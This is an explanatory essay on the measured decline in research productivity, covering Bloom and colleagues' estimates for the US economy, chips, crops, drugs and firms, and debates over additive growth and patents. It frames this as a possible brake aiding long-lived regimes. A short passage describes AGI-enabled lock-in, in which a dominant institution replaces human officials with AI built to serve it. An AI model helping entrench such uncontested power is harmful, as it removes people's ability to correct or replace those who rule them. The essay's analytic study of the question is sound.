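# Declining research productivity as a natural brake on technological change

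## What is research productivity, and why might its decline help a regime to last?

Research productivity is the growth that research produces divided by the research effort. It measures how much an average researcher adds to technological progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known estimate of its decline, a fall by a factor of 41 in the United States since the 1930s. Technology kept improving because far more people worked on it. Economists use the ratio to study growth, but it also bears on whether a political regime could last for thousands or even millions of years.

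New technology has often destabilized regimes. Rulers who want their regime to last for ages could stop invention, but they would lose everything that later inventions would have given them, including, on the longest timescales, a way off the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. Or they could let invention continue and make themselves strong enough to survive whatever it brings. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss both options in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill raises the possibility that invention slows by itself as people use up the discoveries within reach. Rulers might then need to do neither, because falling research productivity would act as a natural brake on one of the forces that bring regimes down.

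### The printing press and the Church

Johann Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) reports that by 1500, 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press and printers had produced nearly eight million books. Books eventually became about 85 percent cheaper. The Catholic Church was among the printers' biggest early customers, ordering indulgences, papal bulls, liturgical books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. It would have struggled to suppress the trade anyway, because it did not control many of the universities, which were then the main centres of intellectual life.

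In 1517 Martin Luther attacked the Church over indulgences and much else. Within three years his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. The Christian History Institute's *Preachers and printers* points out that John Wycliffe and Jan Hus had also written prolifically against the Church, a century or more before, but had no printing press to spread their work. The Church condemned Wycliffe and burned Hus, and neither man's movement spread across Europe as Luther's did.

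None of this proves that the press caused the Reformation. Literate, prosperous and self-governing cities might have welcomed both printers and reformers even if neither influenced the other. To address this problem, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz. Printers spread out from Mainz in rough circles, so distance helps predict which cities had an early press, but it should not itself have made a city more or less likely to turn Protestant. In the published version of the study, Rubin (2014) found that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points.

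That effect is large, but it is not a complete explanation. Rubin names other causes, including the Ottoman threat, which pushed the pope and the emperor to make concessions to the reformers. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that print was crucial in Germany in Luther's first years but doubt that the German pattern holds for the rest of Europe. The timing is probably the most troubling part for anyone planning a permanent regime. The Church had been paying printers for decades before its opponents used presses on any scale, and in the 1450s it had little means of knowing how they would be used in the 1520s.

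### Measuring technology and research effort

No common scale exists on which one could count a faster computer chip and a better variety of wheat as so many units of technology. Economists instead infer the level of technology from what an economy produces. Their usual stand-in is total factor productivity (TFP), which means output per combined unit of labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, starts from an equation of the economist Robert Solow:

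Q = A · f(K, L)

Here Q is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and A is technology. Statisticians can observe Q, K and L but not A, so they calculate the growth of A as a remainder. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3%, capital (with a weight of one third) by 3%, and labour (with a weight of two thirds) by 1.5%. Capital then accounts for one percentage point of the growth in output and labour for another, which leaves one point of TFP growth.

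TFP is a remainder, so it includes whatever the other terms miss. Better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers and capital to more efficient firms all raise it, even when nobody has invented anything. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that the figure also depends on how much growth the statistician first credits to other sources, such as education or a better allocation of resources.

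Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, for which they use the average income of male college graduates. This gives the number of "effective researchers", meaning the skilled people the money could have hired. A head count of scientists would leave out their equipment and count a brilliant researcher the same as a mediocre one. Under their measure, $10 billion of spending at a wage of $100,000 counts as 100,000 effective researchers, whether the money went on salaries or microscopes. Dividing by the wage matters because wages rise as technology advances. If spending and wages both double, research effort has not changed, but an analyst who looked only at dollars would wrongly conclude that research productivity had fallen.

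With growth on one side and effort on the other, the definition of research productivity turns into an equation:

growth = research productivity × research effort

If 100 researchers produce 2% economic growth a year, each accounts for 0.02 percentage points. If research productivity halves to 0.01 points each, the same 100 people produce 1%, and the economy needs 200 researchers to get back to 2%. After another halving it needs 400. After 27 halvings in all, it would need more than 13 billion, which is more than the world's population.

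The equation holds by definition, so it cannot explain anything. Anything that makes growth lag behind research effort lowers measured research productivity, whether the cause is a shortage of good ideas, bad management of laboratories or an error in the TFP figures. We need a model to explain why research productivity falls and whether it will keep falling.

### The idea production function

The standard model is the idea production function, which links technological growth to research effort and to the level that technology has already reached. The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual form in 1995:

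growth of A = θ · A^(−β) · S^λ

A is again the level of technology, in practice often TFP, and the left-hand side is A's percentage growth per year. S (for "scientists") is research effort, which one can count in effective researchers. The constant θ (theta) converts research effort into a growth rate, and its size depends on the units of A and S.

The difficulty exponent β (beta) determines how fast research productivity falls as technology advances. If β is 0, the level of technology has no effect, and a research force of constant size yields the same percentage growth forever. Many models of economic growth assume this, including Paul Romer's 1990 model, and Bloom and colleagues set out to test the assumption. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that a given research effort produces, and if β is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter. A negative β would mean that discovery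 gets easier as technology advances.

The crowding exponent λ (lambda) describes how growth changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises growth by only about 41%, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". There is no agreed value for λ. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their benchmark and mention that λ might exceed 1 if researchers who work at the same time help each other enough.

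Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives research productivity as θ · A^(−β) · S^(λ−1). It can fall because technology has advanced while β is above zero, or because the research force has grown while λ is below one. The difference matters if the brake is to last for ages, because the second effect, crowding, is reversible. If half the researchers left, those who remained would become more productive. The difficulty caused by more advanced technology persists unless people forget what they know.

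The two exponents together determine how much growth a growing research force can sustain. For technology to grow at a steady rate, the rise in S^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β) exactly. The first rises at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the second falls at β times the growth rate of technology, so the two cancel when

growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of S

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is one half, research effort that grows by 4% a year supports technological growth of 2% a year. If effort stops growing while β is above zero, nothing offsets the rising difficulty of research, and technological growth slows. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, concludes that long-run growth in ordinary economies therefore depends on growth in the number of researchers, and ultimately on growth in the population they come from.

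### AGI, lock-in and technological maturity

In the literature on long-lived regimes, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Every regime so far has depended on human officials, soldiers and police, who age, change their minds and sometimes rebel. A regime with AGI could instead give their work to machines built to serve it, and could keep spare copies of those machines in many places.

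*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in as an event that largely settles some important feature of the long-term future, so that only a few of the many outcomes possible beforehand still have any real chance. The definition depends on how uncertain the outcome is, not on whether anyone has the power to change it, so it covers a ruler who could change course at any time but almost certainly never will. The same essay defines a dominant institution as a regime or body that has uncontested military and economic power and tries to keep that power.

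Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which there are no major technologies left to invent. After that, no invention could surprise a regime. Declining research productivity would act as a brake before that point, even if no one ever reached it, as new inventions came at longer and longer intervals.

### The brake argument in four premises

The case for a natural brake can be put in four steps:

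1. Discovery gets harder as knowledge grows.
2. Research effort cannot outgrow that difficulty for ever.
3. Technological change is a major source of instability for regimes.
4. The slowdown in discovery therefore eases the problem of a regime that is to last.

The last of these is a conclusion drawn from the other three, listed separately because it could be false even if they were all true.

The claim that discovery gets harder is inferred from the fall in measured research productivity, and critics dispute that inference. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists their main objections: ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or research may have become less disruptive without becoming less efficient. In the model, the question is whether β is above zero for technology as a whole, and whether it will stay above zero in fields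 that nobody has opened yet.

The claim about research effort looks safe as long as researchers are human, because neither the population nor the share of people who work in research can grow without limit. It may not hold for automated researchers, since anyone with enough computers can copy software. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the reasoning about human researchers to automated ones and finds that a fixed population of them cannot sustain exponential growth either. Gains in efficiency, which allow the same computers to run more of them, have to replace population growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the gains will arrive slowly while people still have to do some essential part of the work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect frictions of some kind to end any runaway growth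 in AI research, but treat the point at which this would happen as unknown. The question is therefore how fast automated research effort could grow compared with the difficulty of discovery, and for how long.

Technology is also only one of the things that bring regimes down. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and internal rebellion. These causes overlap with technology, because a new weapon can decide an invasion and a new medium can spread a revolt, so it is hard to say how much past instability would have happened even if technology had not changed. The Reformation is a single case, and historians still argue over how much printing contributed to it.

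Slower discovery would not necessarily help a regime last. Even rare inventions add up over a million years, so the effect depends on how much discovery slows. AI researchers might also bring on a burst of invention first, which the regime would have to survive before any slowdown could help it. And a dominant institution might be so far ahead of its rivals that no new technology could topple it, in which case it would have little need for a slowdown.

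## How far has output per researcher fallen?

In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that the leading growth models did not match the published statistics. In those models research productivity is constant, so five times as many researchers should make an economy grow five times as fast. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but growth did not speed up, which means the average researcher was adding less to it.

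Jones's observation concerned the whole economy, where measured research productivity can fall even if researchers on each product are as productive as before. Suppose an economy grows from 100 researchers and ten products to 200 researchers and 20 products, with ten researchers on each product throughout. Each product improves as fast as before, but the growth rate divided by the total number of researchers halves. Several economists used this argument in the late 1990s to defend the older models. Bloom and colleagues tested it by looking inside single industries, products and firms, wherever they could measure both the progress and the research directed at it.

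They also considered aircraft speed, solar panels, the price of light and the cost of sequencing a genome, but could not measure the research effort behind any of them. The cost of sequencing has fallen extremely fast, so the cases they kept may leave out some of the more productive fields.

### The US economy since the 1930s

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure the output of research as TFP growth, averaged over each decade. They take the figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for the years since 1950 and from the economist Robert Gordon for the two decades before. The Bureau treats research spending as investment and subtracts its contribution when it calculates TFP. Bloom and colleagues add that contribution back because they want to explain the growth that comes from research.

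Their measure of effort starts with investment in intellectual property products, as recorded in the national accounts. Most of this is research and development, but it also includes software, music, books and films. They divide this investment by the skilled wage to get the number of effective researchers.

Dividing by the wage also suits a test of the hypothesis that a fixed number of people can keep an economy growing at a fixed rate. If the hypothesis is true, their spending on equipment will rise in step with wages, and the count of effective researchers will stay constant.

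By this measure, US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. At that rate it halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often just to keep growth constant.

Research productivity has fallen 41-fold, but TFP growth has fallen by only a little under half. Most of the fall in productivity comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort that did not raise growth. Even if TFP growth had stayed level, that rise would have meant a 23-fold fall in productivity. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of 41/23, or about 1.8. If researchers had remained as productive as they were in the 1930s, TFP growth would have risen from 1.5% a year to more than 34%.

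The decline has been uneven. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, so most of the drop had happened by the 1980s. In the 1990s it rose slightly, because TFP growth recovered faster than research effort increased. Because the rate of decline has varied a good deal around its average of 5.1% a year, extending that average into the future is risky.

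The wage series also has a weakness, because the average graduate may be less able than in the 1930s, when far fewer people went to college. If so, the wage of an equally able graduate has risen faster than the series shows, and Bloom and colleagues counted too many effective researchers in recent decades. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), they try two corrections. Adding one percentage point a year to wage growth reduces the estimated decline in research productivity from 5.1% to 4.1% a year, and replacing the wage with GDP per person reduces it to 4.4%. Research productivity would then halve every 16 or 17 years, which is slower but does not change the conclusion.

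The fall in research productivity is as large or larger when researchers outside the United States are also counted. One could argue for counting researchers worldwide, because American companies also use ideas from abroad. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has grown 3.4-fold since 1981. Broader counts of this kind therefore don't support the older models either.

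### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a continuously compounded growth rate of 35% a year. Chips make a good test because the measure of progress is simple and the pace held for nearly half a century.

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 firms that build chip-making equipment. Many of these companies also have other businesses. Toshiba and IBM always had many, and semiconductors fell from 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Bloom and colleagues therefore used the share of a firm's patents that concern semiconductors to estimate how much of its research was relevant. Some versions make this adjustment for every firm, and others only for the conglomerates.

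"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. The total fall was between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how much of firms' R&D spending the paper counted as chip research.

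Leaving out early firms would exaggerate the fall, because research effort would seem to start from almost nothing. Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's estimated research in 1971, and a calculation based on Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall in productivity. The study therefore includes other early firms, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. A second check replaces the transistor count with TFP growth in semiconductor manufacturing. The fall is then smaller but still large, between 5-fold and 11-fold.

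The series stops in 2014, but a rough calculation can extend the output side to 2024. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that number every two years, the pace of Moore's law, gives about 218 billion for 2024. The Blackwell chip that Nvidia announced that year is close to this trend, with 208 billion. However, it joins two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each, and a single piece is about one doubling, or two years, behind. Blackwell is also a graphics processor, whereas the original series followed central processors. Chip companies have continued to increase their research spending, so research productivity has probably kept falling.

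Machine learning has a similar record, at least up to 2020. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy describes a master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu that compares progress on standard tests with the number of people publishing in each area. Progress on 56 measures of computer vision performance did not visibly accelerate, even though the number of researchers grew about tenfold. The result was the same for language processing. The true increase in effort was probably larger, because a count of authors leaves out the computing power they used, which was growing very quickly.

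### Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat

Farming avoids some of the problems of measuring progress over long periods because an ear of corn, unlike a phone, is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. Bloom and colleagues measure farming progress by the average yield per acre on US farms, after smoothing out the effects of bad weather and pests. Yields across the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year.

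"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research on crop yields in two ways. The narrow measure includes only research on improving seeds by cross-breeding or genetic modification. The broad one adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. Between 1969 and 2009, research on corn grew 23-fold by the narrow measure and its productivity fell 52-fold. By the broad measure, research grew 5.3-fold and productivity fell 12-fold. The true figure depends on how much of the gain in yields came from better seeds and how much from better protection, which nobody knows exactly.

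Growth in corn and wheat yields fell by about half, so the decline in research productivity for those crops reflects both slower progress and more researchers. Soybean yields grew slightly faster at the end of the period than at the beginning, so the decline for soybeans comes entirely from the increase in researchers.

Cotton is the exception under the broad measure of research effort, which includes research on pesticides. Growth in cotton yields almost tripled while broad research effort rose only 1.7-fold, so research productivity increased by 1.3% a year. Under the narrow measure, which excludes pesticide research, productivity fell by 3.4% a year because seed research on cotton grew more than tenfold.

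Yield misses some of what farm research achieves. Clancy notes that pest-resistant crops, for example, save farmers money on pesticides without necessarily producing more per acre. TFP for agriculture as a whole captures these savings. Using the two alternative wage corrections, Bloom and colleagues found that agricultural research productivity fell by about 2.5% a year when they compared TFP growth with American research and by more than 4.5% when they compared it with research worldwide. According to an essay in an OECD volume, agricultural TFP growth in the United States has slowed, and a changing climate or more pests cannot easily explain the slowdown.

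### New drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve every new drug sold in the country, so its lists are a long record of the pharmaceutical industry's output. Bloom and colleagues compare the number of new molecular entities (drugs that are not just versions of existing ones) approved each year with the research spending of the members of the American industry association.

The test for drugs is more lenient than the one for chips or crops. A constant research force has to produce only the same number of new drugs each year, rather than sustain a constant percentage growth rate. Drug research still failed this test, as approvals per effective researcher fell by 3.5% a year from 1970 to 2015 while research effort grew by 6.0% a year.

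Drug researchers had noticed the trend long before. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. Bloom and colleagues' figure implies a halving only every 20 years. The two estimates differ partly because skilled wages have risen faster than prices, so adjusting spending only for inflation overstates the growth in research effort.

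They also cover different years. By 2007 research productivity had fallen to one-eleventh of its 1970 level. By 2014 it had recovered, at least for a while, to one-fifth of that level, more than doubling in seven years.

The recovery does not seem to have continued at that pace. The FDA's drug centre approved 45 new drugs in 2015, 59 in 2018, 37 in 2022 and 50 in 2024. Approvals have shown no clear trend while the industry's research spending has kept growing, so output per researcher has probably stopped improving and may be falling again.

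All of these figures count every new drug equally, even though only two or three in a typical year become commercial successes. A cure for a common disease counts no more than a slightly better antihistamine. If the average drug had become much more valuable, these figures would not show it.

### Cancer and heart disease

To get closer to what medical research is for, Bloom and colleagues estimate how many years of life it saves. Their formula multiplies three quantities:

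years of life saved = share of deaths due to the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in the disease's death rate

Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each person who dies of it loses 20 years of life, and the death rate from the disease drops by 2%. The gain is 0.25 × 20 × 0.02, or 0.1 years per person, which is 100 years per 1,000 people. Gains from treating cancer reached about that level around 1990 and fell to about 60 years per 1,000 people by the 2000s.

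Here too, the test uses a steady gain in years as its standard rather than steady percentage growth, because life expectancy in the United States has risen in a nearly straight line since 1950, by 1.8 years per decade.

There are few records of spending on research into each disease, so Bloom and colleagues count scientific publications instead. The result depends heavily on which publications they include. Between 1975 and 2006, years of life saved per cancer publication fell by a factor of only 1.2, or 0.6% a year. If they count only reports of clinical trials, the factor is 4.8. For breast cancer, the factors are 8.2 for all publications and 22.6 for trials, and for heart disease between 1968 and 2011 they are 5.3 and 25.3. Neither count measures research effort well. The trial count omits laboratory work that never reaches a trial, and both counts weight every paper equally, whether it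 took one person a month or a hundred people a decade.

Research on cancer overall, and on breast cancer specifically, became substantially more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, but its productivity then fell steeply. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields discovery gets easier at first and harder later. If so, a young field's most productive years might still be ahead.

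### Listed companies

The cases chosen for case studies may be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues turned to the accounts of companies on US stock markets. They started with 15,128 firms that had reported research spending since 1980. Because companies do not report their inventions in a common unit, the study uses growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker as signs of innovation, each averaged over a decade.

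The main result is based on the growth rate of sales divided by the number of effective researchers. This ratio fell 9-fold across three decades, or 11.1% a year. The average decline across all the measures was about 9% a year, so after thirty years a firm needs about 15 times as many researchers to grow at the same rate.

These declines are the steepest in the study and probably the least reliable. Sales can grow because a firm enters a new market or buys a competitor. Young firms also tend to grow faster than mature ones, so following the same firms for thirty years would show falling growth per researcher even if inventing had become no harder. Very few firms last that long, so the three-decade result comes from 469 of the original 15,128 firms, and the even larger 40-fold fall over four decades comes from 149.

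Bloom and colleagues also leave out any decade in which a firm shrank, because their framework doesn't allow negative research productivity. When they include these firms and treat their growth as 1%, the sample doubles to 986 firms and research productivity still falls about 10% a year. For the published article they added government census data, which include private companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign ones.

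Changes in research productivity also varied widely between firms. Of the firms that the study could follow across two decades, 22% had rising research productivity. Only 3% had roughly constant productivity, which the older growth models assume.

### How the difficulty exponent differs between fields

The following table gives the main results. Where a crop has two figures, the first covers only seed research and the second adds crop protection. For diseases, the first figure counts all publications and the second only clinical trials.

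| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Difficulty exponent (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | about 3 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% / −6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% / −4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% / +1.3% | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% / −3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
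| Cancer | 1975–2006 | −0.6% / −5.1% | – |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.8% / −10.1% | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% / −7.2% | – |
| Listed firms (sales) | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The medical rows have no β because their output is a number of drugs or years and not a growth rate.

At first sight the row for chips looks wrong. Research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole, yet β, which is supposed to measure how fast discovery gets harder, is the smallest positive value in the table. The explanation is that β relates the fall in productivity to the progress made and not to the years that passed. With the crowding exponent λ at 1, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of technology, so

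β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

Dividing the annual percentage fall in output per researcher by the annual growth rate gives about 0.2 for chips (6.8/35). For the whole economy, the ratio is a little more than 3, because output per researcher fell about 5% a year while total factor productivity grew about 1.5% a year.

Each doubling of the transistor count made research only about 13% less productive, but the count doubled more than 21 times in 43 years, so these losses compounded into a large one. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of TFP cuts research productivity to about an eighth of its previous level, but at 1.5% growth a year, a doubling takes nearly half a century. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept adding researchers to chip development because so many other industries wanted better chips, and that this rapid expansion lowered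 research productivity.

Comparing β between fields requires care because a percentage improvement does not mean the same thing in every field. A chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily twice as useful. If usefulness grew only with the square root of the transistor count, the growth rate in the formula would be halved and β would double to 0.4. Measuring chips by TFP raises β only to about 0.3 with either of the alternative wage corrections. Chips would still have the lowest positive value by a wide margin.

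The values in the table also depend on λ, which is assumed to be 1. If researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that λ is 0.5, a field that grows steadily has a β half as large, because duplication accounts for the other half of the decline. The ratio λ/β, which measures the returns to research effort, stays the same. It is about one third for the US economy and about 5 for chips, so research effort growing by 1% a year would sustain growth of about a third of a percent a year in the US economy and 5% in chips. Erdil and colleagues warn that such estimates can be highly uncertain, partly because the data are poor and partly because the measures of research input and output tend to move together.

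### Other countries

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the analysis of firms for Germany and China to check whether the decline was limited to the United States, where regulations or universities might explain it. According to their later summary, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (2023), research productivity fell by 5.2% a year in Germany, a rate that halves it every 13 years, and by 23.8% a year in China, which halves it every three.

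The German figure is almost the same as the one for the whole US economy, but American firms, whose decline was steeper, are a fairer comparison. The Chinese figure, at which productivity would fall tenfold in a decade, is hard to take as a measure of how quickly ideas run out. Chinese companies expanded their research enormously from a small base in these years, and much of their earlier growth came from adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. When a firm runs out of technology to copy, its growth per researcher falls even if invention is no harder than before.

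The evidence for Japan is more mixed. Clancy reports on a 2019 working paper by Miyagawa and Ishikawa, who compared TFP growth with research effort in Japanese manufacturing from 1996 to 2015. Research productivity rose in some industries and fell in others, and the overall decline was too small to rule out chance. For manufacturing as a whole, they found declines in Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Results for information services again varied, with Germany's research productivity higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before.

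Twenty years is a short period for this kind of measurement, since a few good or bad years of TFP growth can outweigh the trend. Still, the Japanese results and the exceptions among crops and medicines are evidence that research productivity doesn't fall everywhere and all the time, although it has fallen in most places over most long periods.

Until now, growth in the number of researchers has made up for most of the decline, but that growth has slowed. Research employment in the United States rose by 3.2% a year between 1981 and 2002 and by 2.1% a year between 2002 and 2014. With returns to research effort of one third, these rates would sustain TFP growth of about 1.1% and 0.7% a year. Actual TFP growth in American private business was 1.2% a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.7% from 2003 to 2015. This close match overstates the method's reliability, because the formula describes growth over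 the very long run, American firms use foreign discoveries, and the estimate of β already draws on the same TFP figures.

Growth in research employment also slowed elsewhere. After 2002, it fell from 3.7% to 3.1% a year in the 15 countries that then made up the European Union, and from 3.3% to 0.5% in Japan. By the same formula, a country that relied entirely on a research force growing as slowly as Japan's could sustain TFP growth of less than 0.2% a year.

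## Have ideas become harder to find, or only growth?

Bloom and colleagues define their unit of ideas so that a constant flow of ideas makes technology grow at a constant percentage rate. By this definition, a team whose inventions add the same absolute amount to technology every year produces fewer and fewer ideas. Bloom and colleagues concede this, and accept that their title could have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

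Suppose ten plant breeders raise the yield of a crop by two bushels per acre every year, starting from 100 bushels:

| Years since the start | Yield (bushels per acre) | Yearly gain per breeder (bushels) | Yearly gain per breeder (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 150 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The breeders still add as many bushels as they ever did, but their research productivity has fallen by three quarters. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the study, the economist Brad DeLong agreed that research is getting harder if one compares the number of researchers with percentage growth, but asked why that should be the benchmark. He was also unsurprised that innovations do less for people's well-being as people get richer.

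One reason for using percentages is that everyone can use an idea at the same time. A method that saves each worker one hour in a hundred therefore adds more output in a large, rich economy than in a small, poor one, but we can reasonably expect it to raise output by the same percentage in both. However, researchers may not keep finding such methods.

The idea production function shows how much depends on the unit. Multiplying both sides by A turns percentage growth into the absolute gain:

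yearly gain in A = θ · A^(1−β) · S^λ

If the difficulty exponent β is 1, the level of technology drops out of the right-hand side, and a constant research force adds the same amount every year, as the breeders do. If β is between 0 and 1, percentage gains get harder while absolute gains get easier, and if it is above 1, both get harder.

Improving computer chips, where β is about 0.2, has become harder only in percentage terms. A chip researcher in 2014 contributed about an eighteenth as much percentage growth as one in 1971, but more than 100,000 times as many transistors. For the US economy, where β is about 3, research productivity fell in absolute terms too, though by less. Percentage growth per researcher fell 41-fold while TFP roughly tripled, so the absolute gain per researcher fell about 14-fold. Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs in absolute numbers from the start, and approvals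 per researcher still fell.

### Growth in a straight line

In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon argues that technology has never grown exponentially for long. If US TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increment was 2.45% of TFP in the first year, half that after about 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and about 1% after 60 years. On this view, economists saw a postwar productivity slowdown only because they expected exponential growth.

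Both curves fit the past well, so Philippon compares them by their forecasts. A straight line based on the figures from 1947 to 1983 comes close to what happened by 2019, while an exponential curve based on the same figures ends far too high. From 1890 to 2019, the typical error of a 20-year forecast for the United States was 14.5% of average TFP with the additive model and 20.9% with the exponential one. The additive model also gave better forecasts in each of the 23 countries with long records.

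In the additive model, TFP grows in a straight line, but income per person rises by a larger amount each year because better technology makes it worthwhile to install more machinery. Income's percentage growth rate still falls towards zero.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the idea again with Bayesian methods, which start with a probability for each model and update it using the data. Even when they gave the additive model a low initial probability, the US data favoured it, and professional forecasters' predictions fitted it too. In their February draft, they claimed strong evidence across countries and periods. In the later version, they make that claim only for the United States and describe the international figures as consistent with the additive model.

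DeLong and Philippon therefore have good evidence against a constant percentage growth rate, but Charles Jones had already rejected that assumption in 1995, and the idea production function also predicts slowing growth when research effort does not rise fast enough. Philippon's equation describes the path that technology took but leaves out how many researchers were needed to stay on it. If the yearly increments were constant while research effort multiplied, then the increment per researcher shrank as fast as effort grew, and steady progress still required more and more researchers.

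The line has also become steeper several times. In British income figures from before 1890, Philippon finds one break between 1650 and 1700, when growth first became positive, and another around 1830. The US series has a single break, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. Extending the line of the 1820s would have badly underestimated growth in the twentieth century.

When growth is additive, the growth rate falls towards zero, but the amount of new technology added each year does not shrink. If rulers who hope for a natural brake have to fear new weapons and new media, rather than the percentage by which these raise output, they would get no relief between breaks, and a new break would make matters worse.

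### Patents per research dollar

Total factor productivity (TFP) may be a poor measure of new ideas. An invention raises productivity only after a company has built it, sold it and persuaded people to use it, and any of those steps could go wrong. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore look separately at how many patents companies get from their research and how much companies grow when they get patents.

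They linked US patents to Census Bureau records on private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. The patent counts only include applications filed through 2016, because the patent office takes years to decide on some of them. Earlier studies had mostly used publicly traded companies, as Bloom and colleagues did in part of their work. Those companies' share of patents by American owners fell from 63% to 55% over the period. Manufacturers' share of patents fell even more, from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, as the shares of software, wholesale and professional-services firms grew.

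Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell overall among listed companies but rose by about half in the wider sample of all companies. Fort and colleagues adjust only for consumer prices, not for skilled workers' wages, which have risen faster, so the increase per effective researcher was probably larger.

They also estimated how a company's patenting varies with its own research spending. In the late 1970s, a company with 10% more accumulated research spending got about 2.5% more patents. By 2012–2016, it got about 4.6% more. Doubling a company's research still does not double its patents, but an extra dollar buys more of them than it used to. These are correlations, and a company that sees a promising opening may increase both its spending and its patenting. That would explain the rising trend only if such openings had become more important over time.

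Many patents protect trivial inventions, so Fort and colleagues repeat the exercise with breakthrough patents. They use a measure that Bryan Kelly and colleagues devised in 2021, which compares the wording of patents. A breakthrough differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, and Fort and colleagues keep the top 5% by this measure. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen food as examples. The essay reports a threefold rise in breakthroughs per research dollar since 1977. Breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet, collapsed around 2000, and had begun to recover when the series ended with applications from 2011. Fort and colleagues interpret this pattern as a new field producing a burst of inventions and then maturing. That is compatible with productivity falling within each field but not across all of them,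 provided that new fields keep opening.

If a growing stock of knowledge makes invention harder, it should do so for everyone. Fort and colleagues tested this by measuring the average number of patents companies obtained in each five-year period, adjusting for each company's research and usual rate of patenting. They tried 18 combinations of patent measure, research measure and sample, and found a steady decline in only two. But one of these compares ordinary patents with research spending, the combination closest to the original claim, and they accept that it lends some support to the view that patents are getting harder to obtain.

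They found that the link between patents and growth had not weakened. When a company's stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. By contrast, the growth not explained by patents, company size or company age rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to roughly its late-1970s level. Part of that peak is an artefact, because the census of financial companies began only in 1992.

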